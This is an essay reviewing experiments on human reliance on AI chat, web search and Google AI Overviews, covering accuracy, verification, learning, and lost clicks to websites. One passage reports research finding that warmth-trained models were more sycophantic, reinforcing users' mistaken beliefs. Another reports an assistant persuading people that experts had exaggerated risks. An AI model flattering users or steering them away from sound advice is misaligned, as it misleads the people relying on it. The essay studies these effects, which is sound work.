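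The paper emphasizes that this effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same size (0.66, p = .057) and just missed the usual threshold for significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with answers in general, right or wrong. That would increase overreliance, reduce underreliance, and leave the acceptance gap about the same.

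The evidence for even this general effect is weak. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement across all answers, but the test of that prediction was not significant (p = .077). Warmth also made no significant difference to how many questions people got right. Only seven participants mentioned the tone, and four of them gave it as a reason for doubt.

A second experiment by the same researchers found no such effect. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the UK about a fictional flood-barrier project. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for its risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version they saw. A warm tone made no detectable difference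 to these decisions (p = .607).

The two experiments tested different things. The flood-barrier task had no right answer, and participants had nothing at stake and no web pages to compare with the assistant's claims. Even so, the second result is a reason not to treat the doubled odds in the first as settled.

Training a chatbot to be warm can also do harm by changing what it says. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to be warm made more errors and were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' mistaken beliefs. The two experiments above could not detect this effect because their warm and neutral versions made the same points. In practice, a friendlier chatbot might mislead people more often even if its tone has no influence on them.

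### An earlier experiment with medical questions

*The Decision to Verify* had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what people would have found on their own, but an earlier experiment can. For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers with links, which Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated that July. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were right.

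People who saw the AI answers reported doing their own web search for about 19% of questions, compared with 93% among people who saw none (both figures are statistically adjusted). Many said they had read the sources linked in the answer instead. But some apparently read only the titles, and one participant took a link title that matched the answer as proof that the answer was right.

Seeing the AI answers made people less accurate overall, at 64% compared with 74%, and slower, at 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6. Some people with access to the AI saw answers with an expression of doubt added to half of them. *I’m Not Sure, But…* also reports how often each group was right, depending on whether the AI was:

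| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answer with no doubts | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half the answers began with words like "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Half the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 47.8% |

On questions the AI got wrong, nearly two-thirds of people without it found the right answer, compared with a third of those who saw its plain answers. People were assigned to the groups at random, so seeing the wrong answer caused the difference. The right information was on the web, but people who saw the AI's answer were less likely to find or accept it.

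The overall loss of accuracy depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If people behaved as they do in the table regardless of how accurate the AI was, its plain answers would improve their accuracy once it was right more than about 75% of the time. Current systems are well above that on most questions.

Expressions of doubt in chat answers improved people's accuracy, particularly when worded in the first person. Among people who saw "I'm not sure" on half the answers, overall accuracy rose to 73%. They did their own web search for 34% of the answers with an expression of doubt and 23% of those without one.

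Kim and colleagues added the doubts at random, so the doubts didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The improvement must have come from making people more careful. Doubts that appeared mainly on wrong answers would probably help more, because they would also help people see which answers to check. However, people who saw the first-person doubts were less willing to use the system in future than those who saw plain answers (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

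### When a check pays

A check can correct a wrong answer, but it can also lead someone to abandon a right one. Whether it is worthwhile on balance depends on how often the chat is right to begin with:

gain = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*

Here *a* is the chat's accuracy, *r* is the share of its wrong answers that a check corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers that a check overturns. The gain is the change in accuracy compared with accepting every answer.

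As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that checking corrects half of the wrong answers and overturns only 2% of the right ones. Someone who checks 1,000 answers would get these results:

| Chat's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 10 | +240 |
| 80% | 100 | 16 | +84 |
| 90% | 50 | 18 | +32 |
| 96% | 20 | 19 | +1 |
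| 98% | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Checking every answer raises the share of right answers by 3.2 points when chat is 90% accurate, but lowers it by about one point when chat is 98% accurate. The person checks equally well in both cases, but at 98% there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to change to wrong ones. The gain is zero when *a* equals *r* / (*r* + *s*), which is about 96% in this example.

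The experiments suggest that an *s* of 2% is optimistic. We can treat everything that people did with an answer as one check, including doing nothing, and work out the accuracy above which they would have done better to accept everything:

| Study | Wrong answers corrected (*r*) | Right answers overturned (*s*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, plain answers | 33% | 11.5% | 74% |
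| Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure" on half | 48% | 10% | 83% |
| *The Decision to Verify* (estimated) | 29% | 33% | 47% |

These break-even points are probably too low for everyday use, because both teams chose questions that are hard to look up, and the second team chose ones on which sources conflict. A person checking a museum's opening hours will hardly ever reject a right answer. But searching can make people's judgments less accurate, as it did for the false news articles in one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

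By the same formula, people may do better to check selectively. Suppose a chat is 98% accurate, so that 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and someone can pick out 200 answers that include 10 of those errors. With the same *r* and *s* as before, checking only those 200 would correct five errors and overturn about four right answers. The net gain would be about one right answer, whereas checking all 1,000 would lose about ten. But this works only if people can tell which answers are doubtful, and participants in *The Decision to Verify* opened web pages just as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

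Another approach is to overturn fewer right answers. Someone who finds a page that contradicts the chat can look further before switching answers. When the chat is very accurate, avoiding wrong switches may matter more than catching additional errors. At *a* = 0.98, a check that corrects only 20% of errors would still raise accuracy if it overturned no more than 0.4% of right answers. A second AI might be this kind of check, since it would usually agree with right answers but might also repeat many of the wrong ones.

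### Why stakes still matter

The formula counts every answer equally, but some mistakes are much worse than others. At 98% accuracy, the checks in the illustration overturn about two right answers for every wrong one they correct. They are still worth doing if believing a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as abandoning a right one, which may well be true for drug interactions.

Checking also takes time. At 90% accuracy, a person would have to check about 31 answers to get one more right answer, which would take about an hour at two minutes each. Many people would spend that long to avoid a mistake about their mortgage, but few would do so to avoid a harmless one.

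### What better checking might look like

Checking well takes more than opening pages. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were not significantly more likely to check. But when the chatbot was wrong, they were more likely to end up with the right answer (the odds were 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in familiarity, p = .012). The researchers suggest that these people were better at judging what they found.

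However, knowing about AI does not always make people more cautious. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they considered it less competent. Both studies relied on people's ratings of themselves, which may partly reflect confidence.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to give the right answer (odds × 0.64, p = .005). Perhaps they had heard the wrong answers before. Many people know, for example, that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal and that elephants recognize themselves in mirrors.

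*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people on what in an answer helps people notice errors. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the chat gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. As in Si and colleagues' experiment, contradictions helped people notice some errors, and people can look for contradictions without opening another page.

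The wrong answers in *The Decision to Verify* suggest that people could also do a quick check by comparing the answer with each condition in the question. French Guiana does have more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory, not a country. Mosquitoes do kill more people than any tigress, but the question is about a single animal that eats people. Someone could catch either error by rereading the question, without finding a new source.

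The mirror question requires a different search. A person who looks up "elephants mirror test" will find a real 2006 study that seems to confirm the chatbot's answer. That study doesn't show that elephants were first, and a 2001 study had already reported the same ability in dolphins. To test the claim, the person has to look for an earlier case, for instance by searching for "animals mirror test history". The experiment didn't record what people typed, so we can't tell from it whether those who got this question right searched this way.

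## Do people reach better answers with chat, with search or with both?

Chat usually gets people to an answer faster than conventional search, but whether that answer is more likely to be right depends on the question. Studies that compare the two measure outcomes including whether people end up with a correct answer, how much time and effort they spend, how satisfied they are, and what they remember later. Chat can do well on some of these and poorly on others. For example, a student revising for a biology exam might get a correct explanation from chat in ten seconds and be very happy with it, but forget it by the day of the exam.

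### Correct answers

In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly assigned 95 people to do three tasks with either ChatGPT or Google. Average scores were almost the same, at 8.55 out of 10 with ChatGPT and 8.77 with Google.

The gap between the two groups differed greatly by task. On the fact-checking task, people with ChatGPT scored 5.83 and people with Google scored 8.37, according to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*. If the three tasks counted equally toward the overall averages, the ChatGPT group must have averaged about 9.9 on the other two and the Google group about 9.0. Xu, Feng and Chen suggest that ChatGPT's convenience discouraged people from looking further. The experiment also predates ChatGPT Search, so people had to leave the chat to look further.

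Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, found a clearer advantage for ChatGPT. They asked about 1,500 Americans to choose the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. Each person had either ChatGPT or Google as the main tool and could also visit other websites. People with ChatGPT chose correctly more often, especially among the theme parks, where the relevant information was harder to find. There 59% of them were right, compared with 39% of people with Google, according to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*. Guessing among three parks would give 33%, so searching with Google had hardly helped. (The institute's summary does not give the version of ChatGPT, but the experiment predates the models of 2026.)

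In the SUV experiment, which Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) have since published, people using chat did worse than people using search on the last pair of cars, which the chat tool tended to get wrong.

Comparing the chat's accuracy with that of people who search helps reconcile these results. People who accept every chat answer are right as often as the chat is. On the last pair of SUVs, 93% of people with a search engine chose correctly, so a chat tool would have had to be right more than 93% of the time to do better. On the theme parks, it would have had to be right more than 39% of the time. A tool that was right 60% of the time would therefore do much better than search on the theme parks but much worse on the SUVs' cargo space.

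This comparison assumes that people get as much from the chat as it can provide, but in a medical trial they did not. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (all 2024 models) or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

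When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than people using their usual sources.

Some participants left out important symptoms, and some did not take up a correct suggestion from the chat. Leaving out details is rarely a problem in a shopping experiment, where the task sheet lists the criteria and people can paste them into the chat. Someone with a headache has to decide which details to type and may not know that a stiff neck matters.

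### Time, effort and satisfaction

The evidence that chat saves time is more consistent. In Xu, Feng and Chen's study, participants reported spending 11.35 minutes on the three tasks with ChatGPT and 18.75 minutes with Google. Kaiser and colleagues also found that people were faster with ChatGPT, seemingly in large part because they read less. In their study, 12% of people using ChatGPT visited another website, compared with 73% of those using Google.

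Citations do not seem to remove this advantage. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, had people do three types of task with Bing Chat, which cites web pages, and ran the same study with the ordinary Bing search engine. Bing Chat took less effort and gave people a better experience, and they found its information no less credible. Participants judged credibility themselves, so the result does not establish that the answers were equally accurate.

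Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, people using ChatGPT rated the quality of the information higher than people using Google did (5.90 compared with 4.62), but their scores were no better. In *From Search to Dialogue*, an online experiment, 120 people did learning tasks with both ChatGPT and Google. They had a better experience with ChatGPT and were more satisfied with their learning when they used it.

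Kaiser and colleagues' participants preferred Google for future searches, even though the ChatGPT group had been faster and more accurate. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions attributes this partly to habit and trust in search engines. Each participant had also used only one of the two as their main tool, so they could not see that the ChatGPT group was doing better.

### Forty minutes on osmosis

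Yang and colleagues sorted by purpose the queries of 20 students, who made up half of the participants in a randomized experiment on learning. Another 20 undergraduates did the same 40-minute task, on osmosis and diffusion, using only the search page. Both groups took notes and knew they would be asked questions afterward.

Everyone took the same multiple-choice test before the task, right after it and a week later. It is an established test of common misconceptions that biology teachers helped develop. Its 18 questions come in pairs, the first asking what happens in a situation and the second asking why.

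Yang and colleagues measured learning as normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a student actually made:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 9 right answers to 13 has gained 4 of a possible 9, or 0.44. These are the medians for each group:

| | Search and chat | Search only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score beforehand | 50% | 61% | .201 |
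| Gain straight after | 0.47 | 0.26 | .067 |
| Gain a week later | 0.38 | 0.17 | .208 |
| Web results opened | 5 | 9.5 | .006 |
| Minutes reading web pages | 13.2 | 21.4 | .026 |
| Minutes on the search page, including any chat | 10.1 | 4.0 | < .001 |

According to the paper, students learned more with the chat, but the effect "dissipated" within a week. The medians do not show the effect fading, since both groups' gains fell by 0.09 over the week and the gap between them stayed at 0.21.

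The statistical evidence that chat helped was weaker after a week. When each student with chat is compared with each student in the other group, the student with chat had the larger gain in about 67% of pairs straight after the task and about 62% a week later, where 50% would mean no difference. With 20 students in each group, both figures could be due to chance, so the experiment is too small to show either that chat helped or that its benefit faded.

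Another problem is that the chat group started with lower scores. A student who began at the chat group's median of 9 right answers out of 18 and made its median gain would finish with about 13.2. In the search-only group, the same calculation goes from 11 to about 12.8. A week later, the figures would be 12.4 and 12.2. Medians do not combine exactly like this, but the two groups seem to have finished with similar scores. Normalized gain is meant to adjust for different starting scores, but it can't do so fully, because people who score low partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time, whatever they have studied with.

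Students with the chat did at least as well as the other group while spending about eight fewer minutes reading web pages. Two of them never opened a web result. The chat group did not feel that they had learned more or had an easier task than the other group.

They also trusted the chat less than the search results beside it. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for trustworthiness was 5 for the chat and 6.5 for the search results (p = .010). They tended to rate the chat lower on accuracy, credibility and reliability too, but those differences fell just short of significance. They still used the chat heavily, typing an average of 8.5 queries into it. That probably did little harm, since osmosis is standard textbook material that even an early model like GPT-3.5-Turbo was likely to get right.

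### Shallower knowledge

In a much larger comparison of the two tools, Melumad and Yun found that people learned less deeply from chat than from search. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, people looked up a topic with Google or ChatGPT, wrote what they had learned as advice for a friend, and judged how much they had learned.

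People who had used ChatGPT wrote less informative advice than people who had used web search. The researchers then showed advice from both groups to 1,501 people who did not know which tool the writers had used. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these readers found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

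To test whether ChatGPT had supplied worse material, Melumad and Yun gave people identical facts through both tools in some of the experiments, and the difference remained. Their explanation is that people who search understand the topic better because they have to find sources, choose among them and fit them together, which is work that a summary saves.

*Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a diary study of people using either ChatGPT or Google, offers some support for this explanation. People using Google said that choosing their own sources gave them more control over what they read, while people using ChatGPT mostly let it choose for them. In 98 diary entries from the ChatGPT group, the researchers found only seven instances of anyone checking whether the information was accurate.

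Melumad and Yun judged knowledge by what people wrote and reported soon after looking something up, so their results do not show that people forget more of what they learn from chat. People may also have known more than they wrote down. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone with a finished summary therefore had little reason to add to it.

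This also helps explain why Yang and colleagues found no such harm. Their students expected a test, took notes, and had both chat and web search. A multiple-choice test may also miss losses that show up when people have to explain something in their own words.

How people use chat for learning probably matters as much as whether they use it. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 students practiced math problems with ChatGPT, with a version set up to give hints but not answers, or with no AI. During practice, both AI groups did better than the group without AI. In a later exam without notes, students who had used ordinary ChatGPT did worst, and the hints group did about as well as those who had practiced without AI. No group had a search engine, but the experiment is a clear case of chat improving people's answers while they use it and harming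 the answers they can give later without it.

### Should chat replace search or stand beside it?

A ticket site or online shop can replace its existing search tools with chat or offer chat alongside them. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, tested the two options in March and April 2026. They asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to look through about 4,000 real New York City events from Ticketmaster and choose the one they would most like to attend.

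The conventional tool in this study was a set of filters like those on most ticket sites, with menus for the date and type of event and a box that matched exact text. It did not search the web. The researchers randomly assigned 104 people to use the filters, 156 to use a chat window, and 102 to use both. The chat could recommend only events from the same catalog as the filters.

Allu and Kagan judged the quality of people's choices by measuring how much they valued the event they chose. For each cash amount on a list from $0 to $50, participants said whether they would rather have the money or a ticket. One participant in 20 then received whatever they had chosen for a randomly picked amount. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who exaggerated the ticket's value might get a ticket when they would have preferred the cash.

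| Average | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |

Chat alone did worst on every measure. It was significantly slower than the other two and left people less satisfied. On value, only the difference between chat alone and both tools was significant (p = .024), so the $3 gap between chat and filters could be due to chance. People with both tools did not differ significantly from people with filters on any of these measures, unsurprisingly, since 51% of those with both tools used only the filters.

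Chat was slower in this study, where every event was already in a single list, but it saved time in the other studies, where people would otherwise have had to piece answers together from several web pages. The average chat session lasted 49 seconds longer than the average session with filters. People using chat spent 40 seconds waiting for replies and, by the researchers' estimate, about 29 seconds longer typing, but about 20 seconds less looking at events. A faster system could remove much of the delay.

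### People who don't know what they want

The loss in value occurred mainly among the 35% of participants who said they had started with no particular event in mind. In this group, Allu and Kagan estimate that people with chat valued their chosen event $15.89 less than people with filters and $21.14 less than people with both. These estimates allow for tickets being worth more than $50, the highest amount on the list. Among people who had a specific event in mind, they found no significant differences in value between the tools, and they conclude that these people do just as well with chat.

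Their satisfaction ratings are evidence against that conclusion. People looking for a specific event rated the one they chose about one point lower with chat than with filters. The gap was smaller among people with no event in mind (0.68 points), and both gaps were statistically significant. The researchers asked participants whether they had a specific event in mind only after the search, when a frustrating session could have changed their answer. Only 18% said they did, so any estimate for this group is imprecise.

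Allu and Kagan give two explanations for chat's poor results. The first is that an empty chat box doesn't show what is available. The catalog had three categories (music, sports, and arts and theater). People who had only chat searched an average of 1.10 categories, compared with 1.87 for people who had only filters and 1.62 for people who had both. One person asked the chat for "food related events", but the catalog had no food category, as the menu would have shown.

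The second is that writing prompts and waiting for replies tires people, so they settle for an event near the top of the list. Of the people with chat, 63% chose one of the first ten events they saw, compared with 49% of those with filters. The chat ranked events by how closely their descriptions matched the request, which is a poor guide to what someone who wants "something fun this weekend" would enjoy. But as Allu and Kagan acknowledge, people may also have stopped at the first ten because the list had nothing better further down.

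### Did a stronger model help?

Allu and Kagan randomly assigned people in the chat group to gpt-4.1-mini (released in April 2025), gpt-5.2 (December 2025) or gpt-5.4 (March 2026). They found no significant differences between the models in value, time or satisfaction, and they advise companies to spend money on the interface rather than on a more capable model.

The experiment supports only part of that advice. The same separate program turned every request into a search and picked the events. The three models then received the same list and differed only in how they worded the reply. A stronger model might have helped by running several searches, asking what kind of evening the person had in mind, or mentioning a category they had overlooked, but the models could not choose the events in this experiment.

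The estimates are also imprecise. People with gpt-5.4 valued their event about $5 less than people with gpt-4.1-mini, with a margin of error from roughly $16 less to $5 more, so better-written replies made no detectable difference. The effect of better searching remains untested.

### Do people get the best of both?

In principle, people should reach better answers with both chat and search than with either alone. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes how students could use AI to clarify a problem or draft an answer, then use a search engine to confirm the facts and revise.

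People who can use both chat and search do not seem to get the full benefit of having both. In a second experiment, Xu, Feng and Chen let participants use both ChatGPT and Google, and their results fell between those of the ChatGPT-only and Google-only groups. The researchers say participants often picked the more suitable tool for the task. But if they had always done so, they should have beaten both groups. Based on the first experiment's scores, someone who used Google to check facts and ChatGPT for everything else would average about 9.4, compared with 8.55 for ChatGPT alone and 8.77 for Google alone.

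Participants had no scores to guide them, so they had to predict which tool would do better on a task they had not yet tried. The programmers whom Yen and colleagues interviewed said they couldn't do that even after years of practice with search. In the Regensburg study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who used both chat and search were right least often, but they had also faced harder questions.

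### The tool, the task or the model?

To show that a difference comes from the tool itself, researchers have to give people the same information in both forms. Melumad and Yun did this in some of their experiments, as did Allu and Kagan with their catalog. In both cases, chat had a drawback that more accurate answers would not remove. People did less work to piece a topic together, or saw less of what was available. Better design might reduce these drawbacks, for instance by having the chat list the categories before people begin to type.

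How much time chat saves depends on the task. It saved people a lot of time when they would otherwise have had to read and combine web pages, but no time when they only had to pick from a list.

Correctness depends mostly on the task and the model together, so these results are the most likely to be out of date. The low fact-checking scores in *ChatGPT vs. Google* come from a chat system that predates ChatGPT Search, and the SUV errors come from GPT-3.5. A current system that looks up the specifications would probably get the cargo space right. The low trust that Yang and colleagues measured may also be out of date, because their chat gave no sources. People found Bing Chat, which did give sources, as credible as ordinary search.

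Bean and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to old models. Given the full scenario, those models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so better medical knowledge would add little. To help people more, a newer model would have to ask about the symptoms they leave out. Another trial would be needed to show whether current models do this well enough to help the public.

Researchers could test directly whether differences in results come from the model or the task by repeating an old experiment with an old chat system, a current one and a search engine. If the current system scored higher than the old one on the same questions, the improvement would be due to the model. The task would explain the results if search still did better than chat on fact-checking and worse on simple look-ups. Google results pages were mostly lists of links when Xu, Feng and Chen ran their experiment,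 but today they often open with an AI-written answer. Unless the researchers removed that answer, they would be comparing one kind of chat with another.

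## Does an AI summary on the results page replace reading the sources?

When Google puts an AI Overview above its results, people open noticeably fewer websites, and very few open the pages the summary cites. It is harder to tell whether they lose anything, because they seem equally satisfied with and without the summary.

### Hiding the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied how the summaries affect people's behavior. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, scrolling and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026, and searched for whatever they normally would.

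The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second, of 374, the extension removed the AI Overview whenever Google produced one and moved the other results up. The third, of 295, got AI Mode for every search. Afterward, over 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. This matters because people who knew the AI Overviews were gone might have behaved differently.

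Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. The April draft of the paper gives these averages:

| Searches | Measure | Google as usual | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced a summary | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no summary | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no summary | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

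When AI Overviews appeared, they cut organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites) by 38%, even counting clicks on links inside the summary. Clicks on ads did not change detectably.

The June revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) barely changed the results. It now reports 39.8% fewer organic clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches with the AI summary. The trade publication PPC Land gives the new averages as 0.37 clicks per search with the summary and 0.62 without it.

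The bottom half of the table is a check on the design. When Google produced no summary, the extension had no summary to hide, so both groups saw the same kind of page and should have clicked equally often. If the second group had included more people who like opening web pages, or if the extension had affected clicking in some other way, a gap would have appeared here too. The gap was 0.03 clicks per search, which could easily be chance.

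The researchers later swapped the two groups as a further check. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that people who now saw summaries clicked less than before, while people who no longer saw them clicked more.

### Which clicks disappear

The loss came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. For these searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary appeared lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 compared with 0.69). But Google decides where each summary goes, so the searches with lower summaries may have been different in other ways. The experiment therefore can't show that moving a summary down the page would restore the clicks.

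PPC Land reports that hiding the summary raised clicks by 0.26 per search on informational searches, where the person wanted to know something. These made up 71% of searches in the revised data. Searches for a particular website, or for something to buy or download, showed no measurable change, but there were fewer of them and they seldom produced a summary.

Before the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they were with using AI tools. When the results page showed summaries, people who were comfortable with AI made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than everyone else. When the summaries were hidden, the two groups differed by only 0.01 clicks. So people who are comfortable with AI are more willing to stop at an AI answer when there is one, rather than less interested in web pages in general.

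Trust in AI showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 0.10 clicks when summaries were present and 0.02 when they were hidden, though this difference could be due to chance. Unlike *The Decision to Verify*, Agarwal and Sen's study measured trust before the experiment, so nothing people read during the experiment can have affected the measurement.

Summaries also reduced clicks more among people over 37 (by about 0.32 per search) than among younger people (by 0.18). This is consistent with the small laboratory study in which older adults relied more on chat once it was available.

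### How much reading is lost overall

The 40% fall in clicks applies only to searches that produce a summary. Across all searches, among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those with summaries made about 51 organic clicks and those without made about 60, a drop of roughly 15%.

The loss for a particular website can be smaller still. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington study found AI Overviews cut referrals from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%, and that Google disputes how the study measured referrals. For that study, Khosravi and a coauthor compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages as Google introduced the summaries in the US (*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi, 2026). English Wikipedia has many readers outside the US, and many searches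 that lead to it produced no summary, so referrals from the searches that did produce one could have fallen by much more than 5%. Unlike a randomized experiment, the comparison also can't rule out that something else changed English traffic at the same time.

Agarwal and Sen found no sign that summaries make up for some of the lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. People with summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, and people without them made about 93. The margin of error on that difference runs from 22 fewer searches without summaries to 12 more, so the experiment rules out a very large effect on how often people search, but not a moderate one.

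### Google's account of the missing clicks

Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, writes in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She says that "quality clicks", where the person doesn't quickly go back to the results, had risen slightly. Reid accepts that someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may not click at all, but says that people still click when they want to explore a topic or buy something.

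In an April 2026 interview, Google's Liz Reid said that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, sees a fact and leaves at once. Reid argued that a person who wanted to read an article for five minutes still wants to (Search Engine Land, *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*).

The results in the revised paper do not suggest that summaries mostly replace quick visits. If they did, quick visits should make up a larger share of visits among people without summaries. Search Engine Journal reports that, with or without summaries, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds and about four in ten clicks led back to the results page. Time spent on the websites did not differ significantly either.

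This is far from what Google describes. In 100 searches that produce a summary, people make about 37 clicks when they see it and 62 when they don't. If 18% of the 37 clicks are quick visits, that is about 7. If the 25 extra clicks made without summaries were all quick visits, the total would be 32 out of 62, or about half. The actual share without summaries was still about 18%, so many of the lost clicks must have been ordinary visits.

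Reid's claim about stable totals is harder to test. If people search more, Google could send the same number of people to other sites each year even though each search sends fewer. The two-week experiment was too short to show whether summaries gradually bring people back to Google more often. Google also hasn't released the data behind its claim about bounce clicks. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Ananya Sen suggests that Google may be measuring something the experiment could not, such as whether people go on to buy anything.

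Google has since begun to show website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that, according to Google, half of the sites appearing in these features daily get a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales points out that these reports can't show how much traffic the AI features have displaced, because they don't record the visits people would have made without those features.

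### Equally satisfied with and without the summary

After two weeks, participants rated Google on a five-point scale for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The averages were almost identical for people with and without summaries, at about 4 on all three.

Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take visits away from websites without measurably improving people's experience. On this reading, people read the summary because it is at the top of the page, but would be just as happy with a good web page without the summary. Few people noticed that the summaries had gone, which is consistent with this.

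The other reading is that summaries save people a little effort that the survey did not detect. Over two weeks, people with summaries made about eight fewer clicks on searches that produced a summary. If each click would have led to a minute of reading, the summaries saved them about eight minutes. Few people would remember such a small saving when asked to rate Google as a whole. In the podcast, Saharsh Agarwal acknowledges that the survey could have missed small improvements in convenience.

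The survey could detect large differences, since people who got AI Mode gave much lower ratings. To detect smaller ones, researchers need to survey people sooner after a search or measure the effort directly. The pre-registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), lists time spent on the search page as a main outcome, but the April draft does not report it. In another team's study, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), people rated each AI summary from 1 to 5 directly after the search. Combining such immediate ratings with random removal of the summary would better test whether it helps.

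Neither interpretation accounts for accuracy. Agarwal and Sen did not grade the answers people came away with, so the experiment can't show whether reading fewer pages left anyone less well informed.

### When AI Mode was the only option

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. A whole conversation counted as one search, so counting each question separately would probably make the AI Mode figure even lower.

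Agarwal and Sen nevertheless treat this part of the experiment as exploratory, because many more people in this group removed the extension, and others installed different extensions that forced Google to show plain web results. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they become different if the unhappiest members of one group leave. The people who stayed with AI Mode were probably those most comfortable with AI, who click less when shown an AI answer. Some of the gap in clicks may reflect who stayed rather than the effect of AI Mode.

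Average satisfaction was 2.9 out of 5 among participants who didn't drop out, compared with 4.0 for people using Google as usual. The 2.9 is probably too high, because those who dropped out would presumably have given lower scores.

The workarounds suggest that people object to having chat imposed on every search. About 18% of searches in the revised data were for a particular website, and a written answer doesn't help someone who wants to log in to their bank. The programmers and students in earlier studies moved between chat and search depending on the question, which this group could no longer easily do. This doesn't show that people dislike AI Mode when they choose it.

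### How often people open the cited pages

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center, in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed records of ordinary browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, and only about 1% of visits to a page with a summary led to a click on a source it cited.

People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% and 16%, respectively. ("Ending a session" could mean as little as leaving the browser for five seconds, perhaps to write down the answer.)

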